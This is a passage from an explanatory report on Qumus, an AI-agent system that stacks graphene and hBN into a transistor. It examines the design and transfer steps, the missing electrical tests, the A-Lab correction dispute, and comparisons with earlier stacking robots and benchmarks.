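Placing the contacts underneath the graphene also avoids a later etching step. If hBN covers the whole graphene flake, metal deposited from above cannot reach it unless someone first etches through the hBN. The disadvantage is that the graphene between the contacts rests on rough oxide. According to *Advances and opportunities for automated robotic preparation of 2D materials*, graphene conducts much better on flat hBN, and enclosing it in hBN on both sides allowed a further improvement. In Qumus's device, hBN under the graphene would have separated it from the gold, unless the hBN piece was small enough to fit between the contacts.

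### Choosing the flakes

The Lab Manager reported that there was no hBN, so the lead agent had the Processing Agent peel some, search the chip and store the flakes it found. The Device Expert could then choose from the stock.

Its programs work with binary masks, which are images where each pixel is either 1 (material) or 0 (no material). There is one mask for each flake, and the programs divide the mask of the electrodes into regions with different functions. To choose the hBN, they turn and shift each candidate over the graphene and look for the position that covers the most. Shi and colleagues do not give a formula, but the natural one is

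coverage = |G ∩ H| / |G|,

where G is the set of graphene pixels, H is the set of hBN pixels after the turn and shift, and the bars mean the number of pixels in a set.

Suppose the graphene is a horizontal strip 30 micrometres long and 10 wide, and the store holds three rectangular pieces of hBN.

| hBN flake (width × height, µm) | Area (µm²) | Best coverage without turning | Best coverage with turning |
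|---|---|---|---|
| A: 25 × 25 | 625 | 83% | 96% |
| B: 15 × 35 | 525 | 50% | 100% |
| C: 20 × 40 | 800 | 67% | 100% |

Flake A covers the most of the strip when turned by 45 degrees, because a square is longest along its diagonal, but the strip's corners still stick out. If the program requires 98% coverage, it rejects A, even though A is larger than B. It then picks the passing flake with the most usable area, which is C.

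### Placing them on the electrodes

The next program calculates where each flake should go, using three kinds of rule. A contact rule might require the graphene to touch two particular electrodes, an overlap rule might require the hBN to lie over the graphene, and an exclusion rule might keep the graphene away from a third electrode. The program first makes a rough layout by lining up the centres and long axes of the shapes, then adjusts the rotation and position of each flake to satisfy the rules as well as possible.

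For this it uses differential evolution, a search method that keeps a collection of trial layouts and improves them by combining them. A layout with two flakes is a list of six numbers, since each flake has an angle, a horizontal position and a vertical position. In the usual version, the program changes one layout by taking three others, a, b and c, and calculating

v = a + F(b − c),

where F is a fixed factor. It replaces some of the numbers in the old layout with those in v, and keeps the result only if it scores at least as well.

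For a single flake, let a = (10°, 4 µm, 2 µm), b = (30°, 6 µm, 3 µm), c = (10°, 2 µm, 5 µm) and F = 0.5. Then v = (20°, 6 µm, 1 µm). The steps are large at first because the trial layouts differ a lot, and they shrink as the layouts become more alike. The method needs only a score for each layout. This suits pixel masks because a tiny shift often leaves the pixel counts unchanged, so a method that follows the slope of the score could get stuck.

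A two-contact transistor is an easy problem for such a search. If the gold contacts are 10 micrometres apart and the graphene strip is centred across them, it overlaps each contact by 10 micrometres. A placement error of 4 micrometres along the strip would still leave overlaps of 14 and 6 micrometres. The robot in *An AI-driven robotic system for two-dimensional hetero-assemblies* missed the intended position by 2 micrometres or more in about half of its 100 stacks, but an error of 2 micrometres would be harmless here.

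The Device Expert returned the selected flakes, their order and the layout to the lead agent, which passed them to the Processing Agent for stacking.

### Finding a flake again

By this time the graphene chip had been in storage, and a robot arm never puts a chip back at exactly the same position and angle. Qumus therefore has to adjust the flake's stored position, which it measured from the chip's bottom-left corner. A program finds the corner in the live microscope image and matches it to a stored picture of the same corner, which shows how far the chip has moved and turned. If the corner is now at c, the chip has turned by an angle φ, and the stored position is (x, y), the flake is at

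c + (x cos φ − y sin φ, x sin φ + y cos φ).

For example, if the chip turns by 2 degrees, a flake 3,000 micrometres to the right of the corner and 2,000 above it moves by about 126 micrometres, several times the length of a typical flake. Even an error of 0.1 degrees in the measured angle would put the flake's estimated position off by about 6 micrometres, so Qumus needs a second, finer alignment.

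For the fine alignment, it compares the current view with a 20x image from the original search. The program rotates the old image through a range of angles and slides it over the new one, calculating how well they match each time. It tries widely spaced angles first, then closely spaced ones around the best match. For example, a search in steps of 5 degrees, followed by steps of 0.1 degrees within 5 degrees of the best match, would need about 170 angles, compared with 3,600 for a full circle in steps of 0.1 degrees.

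The program compares the outlines of flakes instead of whole photographs, so a change in lighting between the two photographs matters less. The motors then move the stage until the flake is in the right place under the stamp.

### Touching, lifting and setting down

As the stamp's polycarbonate film approaches the chip, light reflected from the two surfaces produces coloured bands called Newton's rings. Each new ring of the same colour means the gap has changed by half a wavelength, or about 275 nanometres for green light. The rings therefore show that the film is close long before a person could judge the gap by eye.

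Qumus detects the contact by subtracting an earlier reference image from each new one, which leaves only what has changed. It ignores changed regions of the wrong size or shape and takes the first remaining region as the point of contact. Qumus moves this point to where it is needed, then follows the contact area as it spreads. It lifts the stamp only when the area covers the whole flake and a safety margin around it.

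If the stamp rises while the edge of the contact area is halfway across a flake, the flake may tear or stay on the chip. The robot in *An AI-driven robotic system for two-dimensional hetero-assemblies* also controls the edge's speed, aiming for 0.5 micrometres per second. At that speed, the edge would cross a 30-micrometre flake in a minute. Shi and colleagues don't report the edge's speed for Qumus.

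After the stamp picks up the hBN, Qumus finds the graphene flake on its chip in the same way, aligns the hBN above it and lowers the stamp again. *Fast pick up technique for high quality heterostructures of bilayer graphene* (Zomer, Guimarães and colleagues, 2014) explains why the graphene comes up with the hBN. Both crystals are atomically flat, so they attract each other more strongly than either attracts the rough oxide. The polymer touches only the top of the hBN, which keeps the surface between the two crystals clean.

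Zomer and colleagues report that the pick-up worked in almost 100% of attempts, not counting those where the person had misaligned the crystals. A motorised stage with a camera can provide good alignment, so this step may be easier to automate than its delicacy suggests. At selected moments, Qumus maps the flakes in view and looks for the target among them to check whether the transfer has worked.

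Finally, Qumus lowers the stack onto the gold contacts and melts the polycarbonate to release the stack, as people do by hand. Shi and colleagues do not give the temperature, but Zomer and colleagues used about 150 °C, and the manual protocol in *Recommendations and tools to enable reproducibility in 2D materials research* uses 200 °C.

### Who washed off the polymer?

After the melting, a layer of polycarbonate still covers the stack. According to its caption, the final photograph shows the stack after this layer was dissolved, but Shi and colleagues do not say whether a person or a machine dissolved it.

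A person almost certainly did the step that uses a solvent. Qumus's listed stacking functions include loading the stamp, finding and aligning flakes, detecting contact, picking up and setting down, but none involves a solvent, and the hardware description mentions no liquid bath.

In other laboratories this is a separate manual step. Zomer and colleagues rinsed their chips in chloroform for 10 minutes, and *Aromatic molecular emitters in a hexagonal boron nitride stack* (2026) describes a 30-minute bath. *Recommendations and tools to enable reproducibility in 2D materials research* recommends short dips in chloroform, acetone and isopropanol in turn, because long exposure to chloroform can contaminate or degrade some crystals. Chloroform is toxic, so the work belongs in a fume hood rather than on an open bench with two robot arms.

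The omission matters little in practice. The crystals are already in their final order and position, and according to *Advances and opportunities for automated robotic preparation of 2D materials*, a final wash is unlikely to disturb the contact between the layers. But the omission does affect how autonomous the run was. Shi and colleagues write that Qumus completed the full process without human intervention. That seems right up to the point where the stack lay on the contacts under its film, but the clean device in the photograph probably needed one more step by hand.

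### What the 90 minutes include

The full process took about 90 minutes and comprised 30 steps and 18 decision-making calls, according to the preprint and The Quantum Insider. It included checking the stock, peeling and finding the hBN, designing the layout and stacking the flakes. Graphene-Info gives the same figures for the dry transfer alone.

The longer list of tasks fits into the time. Qumus took roughly 40 to 50 minutes per round to peel and search for graphene. If hBN takes about as long, some 40 to 50 minutes remain for the design, two pick-ups and the final placement. That is an ordinary speed for stacking, since Zomer and colleagues needed half an hour to stack three crystals by hand, down from one or two days with older methods.

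The total excludes making the graphene, which would have added perhaps another 40 minutes if there had been none in the store. It also excludes the lithography, the preparation of the crystals on their tape and presumably the solvent wash. Only the hBN therefore went from raw material to complete transistor in the hour and a half that Graphene-Info describes.

Shi and colleagues do not define "step" or "decision-making call". The 30 steps must be smaller than the steps in the lead agent's plan, which has at most ten. The 18 calls in 90 minutes average one every five minutes.

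The paper also describes only one such run in detail, although its methods section mentions "transistor devices" in the plural. It is unknown how many stacks Qumus attempted, or how many tore or slipped.

### How hard is the design step for a language model?

*Domain advantage in two-dimensional quantum-device design with multi-modal agentic harness* (Miao, Li and colleagues, November 2026) introduced QlayBench, a set of 54 tests in which an agent designs a device around a real stack of crystals. QlayBench is a useful comparison with Qumus because its agents had to do much of what Qumus leaves to fixed code.

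The tests come from 18 stacks that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had made. Each stack is used for three tasks. In the first, the agent outlines every crystal from microscope images. In the second, it receives correct outlines and draws the device. In the third, it starts from the images and draws the device. The device is a Hall bar, a strip with contacts at its ends and along its sides that lets physicists measure voltages along and across the current. This one has eight contacts, plus connections to gates above and below.

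Miao and colleagues tested six combinations of a language model and an ordinary coding interface. The combinations passed between 6 and 23 of the 54 tasks (11.1 to 42.6%), and the one using Claude Opus 5 did best. The researchers then gave one of the models, GPT-5.6-sol, a specialised set of tools and instructions called QlayBot.

| System | Outlines (of 18) | Drawing from given outlines (of 18) | Images to drawing (of 18) | Total (of 54) |
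|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, ordinary tools | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, ordinary tools | 0 | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6-sol with QlayBot | 11 | 17 | 16 | 44 |

The models could usually draw a device when they had the crystals' positions, but they could rarely work out those positions. Miao and colleagues attribute 193 of the 250 failures with ordinary tools to errors in identifying, outlining or aligning the materials.

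With QlayBot, the model marks a few points inside a crystal instead of tracing its edge. An image-processing program then proposes outlines, and the model picks the one that matches its information about the stack. Other tools align the images and draw the connections. The pass rate rose to 81.5%, from 24.1% for the same model with ordinary tools.

That comparison somewhat favors QlayBot because its result combines several recovery runs, while the model with ordinary tools had a single run. QlayBot also averaged 63.3 minutes and $12.11 per task, compared with 12.7 minutes and $1.71 for the other model. The extra effort may account for some of the gain, but more time alone seems unlikely to explain a rise from 1 to 16 in the full tasks.

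Qumus avoids most of the outlining problem because its language model never traces or selects an outline. The recognition program outlines each flake before the Device Expert needs it. The images are also easier to interpret because Qumus photographs each flake on a plain chip, where the oxide makes the flake visible. The QlayBench agents had to find graphene on a polymer stamp and graphite buried under hBN, and some of their images were mirrored because the stamp was photographed upside down.

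However, fixed code does not remove the danger of a wrong outline. In one QlayBench task, an agent mistook a long feature on the stamp for graphene, placed eight contacts there and checked them against its own outlines. All eight passed, but a comparison with experts' outlines showed that every contact missed both the graphene and the lower gate. Qumus's layout program also scores its designs on the masks it was given, so if a mask left out a faint strip of graphene, the program could approve a layout in which that strip touched the wrong electrode.

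An outline can also be badly wrong without doing harm. Another agent drew a graphene region 5.3 times too large, but the device still scored 0.96 out of 1 because its channel and contacts happened to fall in the right places. A simple transistor should tolerate such errors better than a Hall bar, since the graphene only has to bridge two contacts.

The QlayBench agents are given a finished stack and draw the channel, eight contacts, an upper gate and separate leads to the edge of the chip, whereas Qumus moves two flakes to fit metal that has already been made. Its program chooses six numbers and doesn't have to route any leads. Two contacts can short-circuit in only one way, while eight contacts form 28 pairs that the leads must keep apart. Success with the transistor is therefore little evidence of how Qumus would do on an eight-terminal device, and a laboratory that wanted one would still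 need people to make the contacts, before or after the stacking.

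## Was the transistor shown to work?

Shi and colleagues report no electrical measurements of the transistor. The preprint gives no current, resistance or results from a gate sweep, the standard test in which an experimenter varies the gate voltage and records how the current responds. The published evidence is a set of microscope photographs and a drawing of the structure. It shows that Qumus assembled a transistor structure, but not whether that structure controls a current. The team offers its data on request, so it may have measurements that it left out.

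Qumus itself probably could not have tested the device. The instruments described in the preprint include no needles for touching the contacts and no meter for reading a small current, although the lead agent's prompt gives its job as "fabricating and characterizing quantum devices".

### What the press reported

The Quantum Insider wrote that the finished structure "functioned" as a field-effect transistor (FET), and Graphene-Info called it "a working graphene FET". Neither article cites a measurement or an interview. Both rely on the preprint, in which Shi and colleagues claim the first "AI-fabrication" of such transistors, so the writers most likely assumed that the fabricated transistor worked. The Quantum Insider later refers more cautiously to "basic transistor structures" in the same article. ForkLog's *Scientists Unveil AI System for Graphene Transistor Assembly* uses only the word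 "fabricated", which matches the preprint.

### How to test a graphene transistor

The experimenter connects a voltage source to the silicon back gate and touches fine needles to two of the gold contacts. The experimenter first applies a gate voltage to check for leakage, since almost no current should pass through the oxide into the graphene. The experimenter then applies a small voltage between the contacts, perhaps 10 millivolts, and watches the current while slowly raising and lowering the gate voltage.

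The gate and the graphene behave like the two plates of a capacitor, so a voltage on one draws charge onto the other. The number of charge carriers that the gate adds to each unit of area is

n = C(Vg − V0)/e, with C = ε0εr/d.

Vg is the gate voltage, e is the charge of one electron and C is the capacitance per unit area. C depends on the insulator's thickness d, the constant ε0 (8.85 × 10⁻¹² farads per metre) and εr, which is about 3.9 for silicon dioxide. V0 is the gate voltage at which the graphene carries no net charge. V0 would be zero for perfectly clean graphene, but water or glue on the surface can shift it by many volts.

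Shi and colleagues do not give the thickness of their oxide. If it is 300 nanometres, a common choice, C is about 1.15 × 10⁻⁴ farads per square metre, and dividing by e gives about 7.2 × 10¹⁰ carriers per square centimetre for every volt. A gate 40 volts above V0 therefore adds about 2.9 × 10¹² electrons per square centimetre. That is only about one for every 1,300 carbon atoms, but it greatly changes how well the graphene conducts.

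Below V0 the gate removes electrons, leaving holes that carry current as if they were positive charges. Graphene therefore conducts better as the gate voltage moves away from V0 in either direction, and a plot of its conductance (current divided by voltage) against gate voltage is V-shaped. A physicist would want to see this curve from Qumus's device because a stray bridge of gold between the contacts could also carry current, but the gate would hardly affect that current.

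### Why it never switches off

A silicon transistor can switch off because silicon has a band gap, a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. The gate can leave the channel with almost no free carriers, which reduces the current by a factor of 100,000 or more. Graphene has no band gap, so as the gate voltage passes V0, conduction switches from holes to electrons with no off state in between.

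Real devices also have some carriers at V0. According to the National University of Singapore, charged defects in nearby materials create puddles of electrons and holes in graphene, which scatter the moving electrons. The graphene in Qumus's device rests directly on oxide, so it should have plenty of these puddles, and the bottom of its V-shaped curve would be rounded.

The conference abstract *Next generation 2D semiconductor materials and devices beyond silicon* notes that graphene's lack of a band gap makes it unsuitable for the logic transistors in computers. It is normal for a graphene device to change its current severalfold but never turn off, so this would not count against Qumus.

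### What the curve says about quality

Mobility, written μ, is the speed at which charge carriers drift per unit of electric field. At a mobility of 5,000 cm²/Vs (square centimetres per volt-second), carriers drift at about 500 metres per second when 10 millivolts is applied across a channel 10 micrometres long. Physicists use mobility to compare devices made from different materials. NUS's *Graphene reaches ultimate electronic quality* (2025) describes new records for graphene, which already had the highest mobility of any material at room temperature but had lagged behind gallium arsenide at very low temperatures.

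The contacts matter as well, because current has to pass from the gold into the graphene and out again. For a channel of length L and width W, the total resistance is roughly

R = Rc + L/(W e μ √(n² + n₀²)),

where Rc is the resistance of the two contacts together and n₀ stands for the carriers left over at V0. As an invented example, take a square channel with μ = 5,000 cm²/Vs and n₀ = 3 × 10¹¹ per square centimetre, and apply 10 millivolts.

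| Gate voltage above V0 | Current with good contacts (Rc = 200 Ω) | Current with poor contacts (Rc = 5,000 Ω) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 2.3 µA | 1.1 µA |
| 10 V | 5.5 µA | 1.5 µA |
| 40 V | 15.8 µA | 1.8 µA |

The graphene is the same in both columns, but the gate changes the current almost sevenfold in one and by only about 70% in the other. An experimenter who estimated mobility from the slope between 10 and 40 volts, using

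μ ≈ (L/W) × (change in conductance)/(C × change in gate voltage),

would get about 3,000 cm²/Vs with the good contacts and less than 100 with the poor ones. To avoid this error, physicists use four contacts. Two carry the current, and the other two measure the voltage along the graphene itself. With two contacts, a clear V would still show that the device works as a transistor, though not how good its graphene is.

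Measuring the flake's conductance in a strong magnetic field at low temperature would show whether it is a single layer, because the conductance then changes in steps whose heights differ between one layer and two. A gate sweep without the field would not distinguish them, because both give a V-shaped curve.

### What a photograph can and cannot show

The final photograph, at 100x magnification, shows whether the hBN lies over the graphene, whether the graphene reaches the contacts, and whether the stack has large tears, folds or bubbles. Transfers usually go wrong in these ways, so the photograph rules out many failures.

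An optical microscope cannot resolve details much smaller than about 300 nanometres, so a 50-nanometre-wide crack right across the channel would probably go unnoticed, even though it would stop the current.

The contacts are a greater worry. Qumus laid the graphene on existing gold, which may touch it less closely than metal condensed onto it from vapour would. The underside of the flake had lain on oxide, where water can collect beneath it, and the lithography may have left traces of polymer on the gold. A layer of dirt a few nanometres thick between the graphene and the gold could block most of the current without showing in the picture. The flake might also bridge the edge of a contact and touch less gold than it appears to.

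A photograph also can't reveal a leaking gate. Etching probably left the gold contacts recessed in the oxide, with less insulator between them and the silicon. A pinhole in that thinner layer would spoil the device. The team could have checked for leakage before Qumus started, because the test doesn't require graphene.

### Is "transistor" a fair word?

Shi and colleagues have a reasonable defence. They claim to have fabricated a transistor, but claim nothing about its mobility or how far the gate changes its current. Many laboratories have made this standard structure, and the physics does not depend on whether a person or a robot assembled the layers. If the graphene touches both contacts and the gate does not leak, the current will respond to the gate.

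Measuring a transistor takes different skills and equipment from making one. If a person had carried the chip to another room and measured it there, the result would have been little evidence of how well an AI can run a laboratory, which is the paper's subject. Engineers also routinely call a device a transistor before anyone has tested it.

But the defence depends on electrical contact and an insulated gate, and the photographs don't confirm either. If one contact is dead, there is no current for the gate to control, and the device can't work as a transistor. Testing it would also take little work compared with building Qumus, since a simple gate sweep takes minutes with needles and a meter to hand. The builders of a stacking robot in Shanxi, China, did measure devices it had made.

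The lack of electrical results matters most for the claim that Qumus is an experimentalist. When the user asked for a flake above a given size, Qumus kept working until it had measured one. But when the user asked for a transistor, it stopped once the layers were in place, without checking whether it had made one. It therefore could not have noticed a dead contact and responded by trying a cleaner flake or a slower transfer. Its database can store settings for stacking devices as recipes, but without electrical results Qumus cannot tell which recipes give good contacts.

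The device may well work, since the structure is simple and the flakes appear to be in the right places, but "transistor structure" is the better term until someone publishes a gate sweep. Convincing evidence would also include the leakage current and a control measurement across a pair of contacts with no graphene between them, which should carry no current. Results from several devices would be stronger evidence than results from one.

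### The A-Lab dispute

A-Lab, an earlier autonomous laboratory built by a group at Berkeley, ran into trouble over how it judged its own products. It makes inorganic powders. Robots mix the ingredients, heat them in furnaces, grind the product and shine X-rays on it. The atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays into peaks at particular angles, and A-Lab's software uses the peaks to identify the compounds present. If the intended compound makes up less than half of the product, the system tries another recipe.

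*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described 17 days of continuous work. It originally reported success with 41 of 58 targets, or 71%, when its title had "novel" in place of "inorganic".

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon criticised the results on X. He and colleagues at his university and Princeton then examined each product. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), reported at least one error, and in some cases more, in the analysis of 35 of the 36 compounds that A-Lab had classed as full successes.

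| Error | Compounds affected (of 36) |
|---|---|
| The calculated X-ray pattern fits the data very badly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit is not the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms have the predicted order | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already known | 3 |

They concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The most common error involved crystals in which two metals can occupy the same kinds of position. In the predicted crystals, each metal had its own fixed positions, but chemists already knew of a version in which the metals are mixed at random.

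One example is Mg₃NiO₄, an oxide of magnesium and nickel, which the Berkeley group obtained only after people had reground and reheated the sample. The predicted crystal should produce an extra X-ray peak near 21.1 degrees, and Leeman and colleagues found none in the data. They also looked at the length of the repeating unit of the crystal. In a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, this length should lie between those of the two pure oxides, in proportion to the share x of nickel oxide:

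a = (1 − x) × 4.214 + x × 4.1718 (in ångströms).

The structure file for A-Lab's sample gives a = 4.2031, so x is about 0.26, or roughly one nickel atom for every three of magnesium. The recipe would give the same ratio in an ordinary random mixture, which chemists have studied for many years. Another five products were probably known relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment whose variants the ancient Egyptians used.

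X-rays could hardly have settled the question for some of those five, because tin and antimony, for example, scatter them almost equally. An automatic fit could look excellent without distinguishing the new crystal from the old one. Leeman and colleagues object more generally to testing only for signs of the expected material. They think a chemist should also check whether known materials explain the data equally well.

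Gerbrand Ceder, the head of the Berkeley group, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023, before the formal critique appeared. According to Chemistry World, he supplied further data that he argued confirmed the compounds. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* also quotes him conceding that "a human can perform a higher-quality [XRD] refinement on these samples". Refinement here means adjusting a model of the crystal until its calculated X-ray pattern matches the measured one.

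Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues did not publish a formal correction until 2026. In *Author Correction*, they explain that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes among 57 targets. They checked the X-ray patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of the 40 and judged the other four inconclusive, giving a revised success rate of 63%. Reviewers for *Nature*, which published the original paper, assessed the new analysis.

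The critics examined a different set from these 36, and the two verdicts contradict each other less than they seem to. The corrected paper counts a target as made if the product is either the ordered crystal or a partly disordered version of it. A known random mixture can therefore count as a success, whereas the critics wanted proof of the order that would have made it new. So the correction supports the claim that A-Lab can make most of its targets, but largely gives up the claim of discovery. People also had to do the checking, although the paper had presented data interpretation as something the laboratory did autonomously.

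A copy of the corrected paper in PubMed Central, a public archive, still includes part of the original claim, in a one-sentence summary crediting A-Lab with 41 novel compounds from 58 targets. The description "working graphene FET" could likewise persist after a correction if the Qumus device turns out to have an electrical contact that doesn't work.

Qumus's transistor is shown only in a photograph, which contains no record of a current, so nobody can reanalyse the result as critics did with A-Lab's. The Berkeley group behind A-Lab had published its X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues digitised the plots to recover the numbers, then fitted other crystal structures to them.

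## What had other machines done, and what is Qumus first at?

Shi and colleagues call Qumus the first AI experimentalist for quantum materials, whose electrical or magnetic behaviour depends on quantum effects among their electrons. They also say it is the first AI to create graphene and the first to fabricate complex nanodevices, including transistors. Whether these claims hold depends partly on what counts as AI. Programs that learn to recognise flakes are AI too, and robots that could find and stack graphene existed years before Qumus.

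### A 29-layer stack in 2018

In Tokyo, Masubuchi, Morimoto and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous robotic searching and assembly of two-dimensional crystals*, built a robot that searched chips for flakes and piled 29 of them into one stack. They began by estimating how long a person would need. If it takes a time A to find a flake and B to stack it, and each transfer fails with probability p and ruins the stack, the expected time for N layers is

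T = (A + B)N/(1 − p)ᴺ.

With A and B at 20 minutes each and p at 6%, 29 layers take about 116 hours, which the group rounds to 120. The formula assumes that every failed attempt runs through all 29 layers before the person starts again. Someone who started again as soon as a transfer failed would still need about 56 hours. For two layers the formula gives 90 minutes, the same time Qumus took to assemble its transistor. The comparison is rough, because the formula leaves out peeling and Qumus already had its graphene, but it suggests that a well-trained person would be about as fast as Qumus.

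The Tokyo robot worked in a glovebox, a sealed box of inert gas, so it could handle crystals that decay in air. People peeled the crystals and loaded the chips. Each hour, the robot's microscope then analysed 12,000 images and found more than 400 single-layer graphene flakes, with a false-detection rate below 7%. Qumus works in ordinary air, and Shi and colleagues describe moving it into a glovebox as a critical next step.

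For the tall stack, the robot recorded about 4,600 graphene flakes on 36 chips and 2,000 hBN flakes on 11 others. A person picked flakes from this catalogue and arranged them on a screen. A robot arm brought each chip to the stamp, and software found the right flake by matching the pattern of flakes around it. A person confirmed or corrected the alignment before each pick-up. The job took less than 32 hours of machine time and less than 6 hours of human time. The paper calls the conducting layers graphene in its abstract but graphite in its results, so many were probably more than one atom thick.

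Masubuchi and colleagues took two precautions in their flake search that Shi and colleagues do not describe for Qumus. An earlier program that relied on colour had a true detection rate below 50% on their images, mainly because scraps of tape and other dirt had colours similar to those of thin crystals. The group therefore added a test of smoothness, the entropy

H = −Σ Pᵢ log₂ Pᵢ,

where Pᵢ is the share of a region's pixels that have brightness level i. A clean flake is nearly uniform. If its pixels are spread evenly over four levels, H is 2, while a speck of dirt spread evenly over 32 levels has an H of 5. The program rejects regions where H is too high. A test like this could catch smears of glue that Qumus's colour benchmarks might miss.

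As a second precaution, the group linked the colours to known thicknesses by measuring the electrical behaviour of one-, two- and three-layer graphene in a strong magnetic field. The Qumus preprint does not include this kind of calibration.

By 2018, the Tokyo robot had also found and stacked the crystals for five smaller structures, including three-layer graphene enclosed in hBN. People made the final transfer outside the glovebox, dissolved the polymer and added metal contacts. The group then measured the devices' electrical and optical properties and found that they matched those of the best devices others had made.

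### Layers grown to order

Mannix, Ye and their colleagues eliminated the search for flakes. *Robotic four-dimensional pixel assembly of van der Waals solids* (2022) describes how they grew sheets of molybdenum disulfide and similar semiconductors over whole wafers, then cut the sheets into pieces, called pixels, on a regular grid. Because the grid gives the position of every piece, the robot can follow a written list of coordinates.

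Their robot worked in a vacuum chamber, which kept the surfaces clean. It stacked about 30 layers an hour and built a stack of 80 without an operator. It could also turn each layer to a chosen angle, with a mechanical precision of about 0.2 degrees. The pixels measured 100 by 100 micrometres, 50 times the target area for Qumus's larger flake, but most of these films were made of many small crystals instead of one.

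The group used this control to run experiments that would be very awkward with peeled flakes. One sample had 16 square regions, from one to 16 layers thick, so the group could measure how light absorption changes with thickness from a single set of images. Another sample had four layers of tungsten disulfide, each turned about 4 degrees from the one below. Its atoms had shifted into a new pattern, which the group had not expected at such a large angle.

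The main tests were optical and structural. *Robotically Manufactured Complex van der Waals Heterostructures for Interlayer-Angle-Controlled Combinatorial Solids*, a conference abstract on the same method, mentions electrical circuits on ready-made electrodes as a possibility. Qumus later used ready-made electrodes for its transistor, though with peeled crystals.

### Brookhaven's Quantum Material Press

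The earlier machine with hardware most like Qumus's is the Quantum Material Press, or QPress, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. The laboratory's *Building a Printing Press for New Quantum Materials* announced a plan to combine an exfoliator, a cataloguer, a flake library, a stacker and a measuring station in one automated machine within three years. The prototype exfoliator already let scientists set the pressure, pressing time, number of presses, angle and sideways force.

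Park's *Revisiting 2D materials fabrication with a fully mechanized platform* describes an exfoliator that carries the tape on rollers and controls the whole peeling process in place of human hands. The stacker moves the chip along three axes and the stamp along six, so it can tilt the stamp as it presses. This helps squeeze dirt out from between the layers.

Accounts differ on how well these parts work together. Brookhaven National Laboratory says on its website that robots carry samples through all the stations in sequence. According to *Advances and opportunities for automated robotic preparation of 2D materials*, people still have to exchange samples between the instruments, and the machine's readiness for automation is low. The review is probably the better guide to daily practice, because it dates from August 2026 and was written by people outside Brookhaven. If the website is right,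 a machine could already take a crystal from peeling to stacking before Qumus, and Qumus would be new almost entirely in how it is controlled.

QPress also has equipment for Raman spectroscopy. The review links its roller method to published experiments, including electrical studies of graphene joined to superconducting aluminium.

### The Shanxi robot

A team led by Shanxi University in China posted *An AI-driven robotic system for two-dimensional hetero-assemblies* one day after the Qumus preprint. Its robot, α-Twist, stacks two graphene sheets at a chosen angle and encloses them between two pieces of hBN, a more demanding structure to build than Qumus's transistor. At about 1.1 degrees, known as the magic angle, the graphene pair can become superconducting when cold enough, meaning it carries current without resistance.

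People peel the crystals and use a laser to cut one graphene flake into two parts about 5 micrometres apart. Both parts come from the same crystal, so their atoms start out aligned, and turning one part by 1.1 degrees should give the magic angle. Software recognises the pieces and works out where each should go. The robot then picks them up in order and sets the finished stack down on a new chip.

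In about 200 hours, the robot made 100 of these stacks. The team reports that 52.4% came within 0.1 degrees of the intended angle. Díez-Mérida and colleagues achieved 38% by hand, but the two figures are hard to compare. The Shanxi team apparently judged the angles from ordinary microscope images, using the straight laser-cut edges as a guide, and those edges do not always show how the atoms are oriented.

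An atomic-force microscope gives a more direct answer. Two graphene lattices at a small angle θ produce a larger repeating pattern, called a moiré pattern, with a period of

λ = a/(2 sin(θ/2)),

where a is 0.246 nanometres, the repeat distance of graphene. An angle of 1.1 degrees gives 12.8 nanometres. In one stack the team measured about 12 nanometres, which corresponds to 1.17 degrees. But across six stacks meant to have an angle of 1.1 degrees, the typical error was about 0.5 degrees. The team had also excluded samples with a very uneven pattern or none that it could detect. By its own estimate, magic-angle experiments need an accuracy of about 0.2 degrees, so the figure of 52.4% makes the robot look more precise than its crystals were. Slipping between the sheets probably explains much of the difference.

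### What α-Twist learned

The Shanxi robot records its motor positions, its temperature and a video of every stack. The team used the records from about 70 stacks to train a program with soft actor–critic, a reinforcement learning method. One part of the program, the actor, proposes a change in the robot's movements, and another, the critic, uses past records to estimate how good the outcome will be.

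The program learned to adjust the height of the stamp and the temperature together, so that the edge of the contact area advanced at close to its target speed. The speed had varied widely from one stack to the next, but after training it clustered around the target. The machine measurably improved from its own experience, which Shi and colleagues have not reported for Qumus. However, the improvement was in the steadiness of one movement, and the paper's main results do not compare the share of good stacks before and after training.

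### A superconducting device

People etched the robot's stacks to shape and added chromium and gold contacts and a top gate to make devices. The team describes one device's electrical behaviour in detail. The atomic-force microscope showed an angle of about 1.3 degrees before the robot added the last piece of hBN, but the angle in the finished device was close to 1.1 degrees.

The second figure comes from the number of electrons needed to fill the moiré pattern. Each repeating cell has an area of (√3/2)(a/θ)² and takes four electrons, so the density at which every cell is full is

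n = 8θ²/(√3a²), with θ in radians.

The team measured 2.649 × 10¹² electrons per square centimetre, which gives an angle of 1.07 degrees. Other parts of the device had angles of up to 1.19 degrees. The sheets had evidently turned by one or two tenths of a degree during the final step. This happened to bring them closer to the magic angle, so luck, as well as the robot's accuracy, helped produce the best device.

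When the team cooled the device below a few tens of kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), it became insulating at certain whole numbers of electrons per cell, as expected from theory and earlier experiments. Near 1 kelvin, a superconducting region began to appear. When the team varied the current and the magnetic field, this region responded as a superconductor does. At 0.05 kelvin, another pair of contacts on the same device showed two further superconducting regions, so the device was not uniform.

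This result comes from one well-studied device out of about 100 stacks, and the paper does not establish how many of the others would superconduct. Still, it is strong evidence that a robot can assemble a stack clean enough for delicate effects such as superconductivity, and no comparable evidence exists for Qumus.

### Language models at other instruments

Language models had also run real experiments before Qumus. Boiko and colleagues described an early case, Coscientist, in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023). Coscientist used GPT-4 to look up chemical reactions, write instructions for a robot that dispenses liquids, and carry out two standard reactions that join carbon atoms. People moved the sample plates between instruments. AILA, the agent that operates an atomic-force microscope, followed in 2025.

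Qumus was not the first system to turn a plain-English request into laboratory work, but it carries out a longer sequence of delicate physical steps than Coscientist did, and it moves its own samples.

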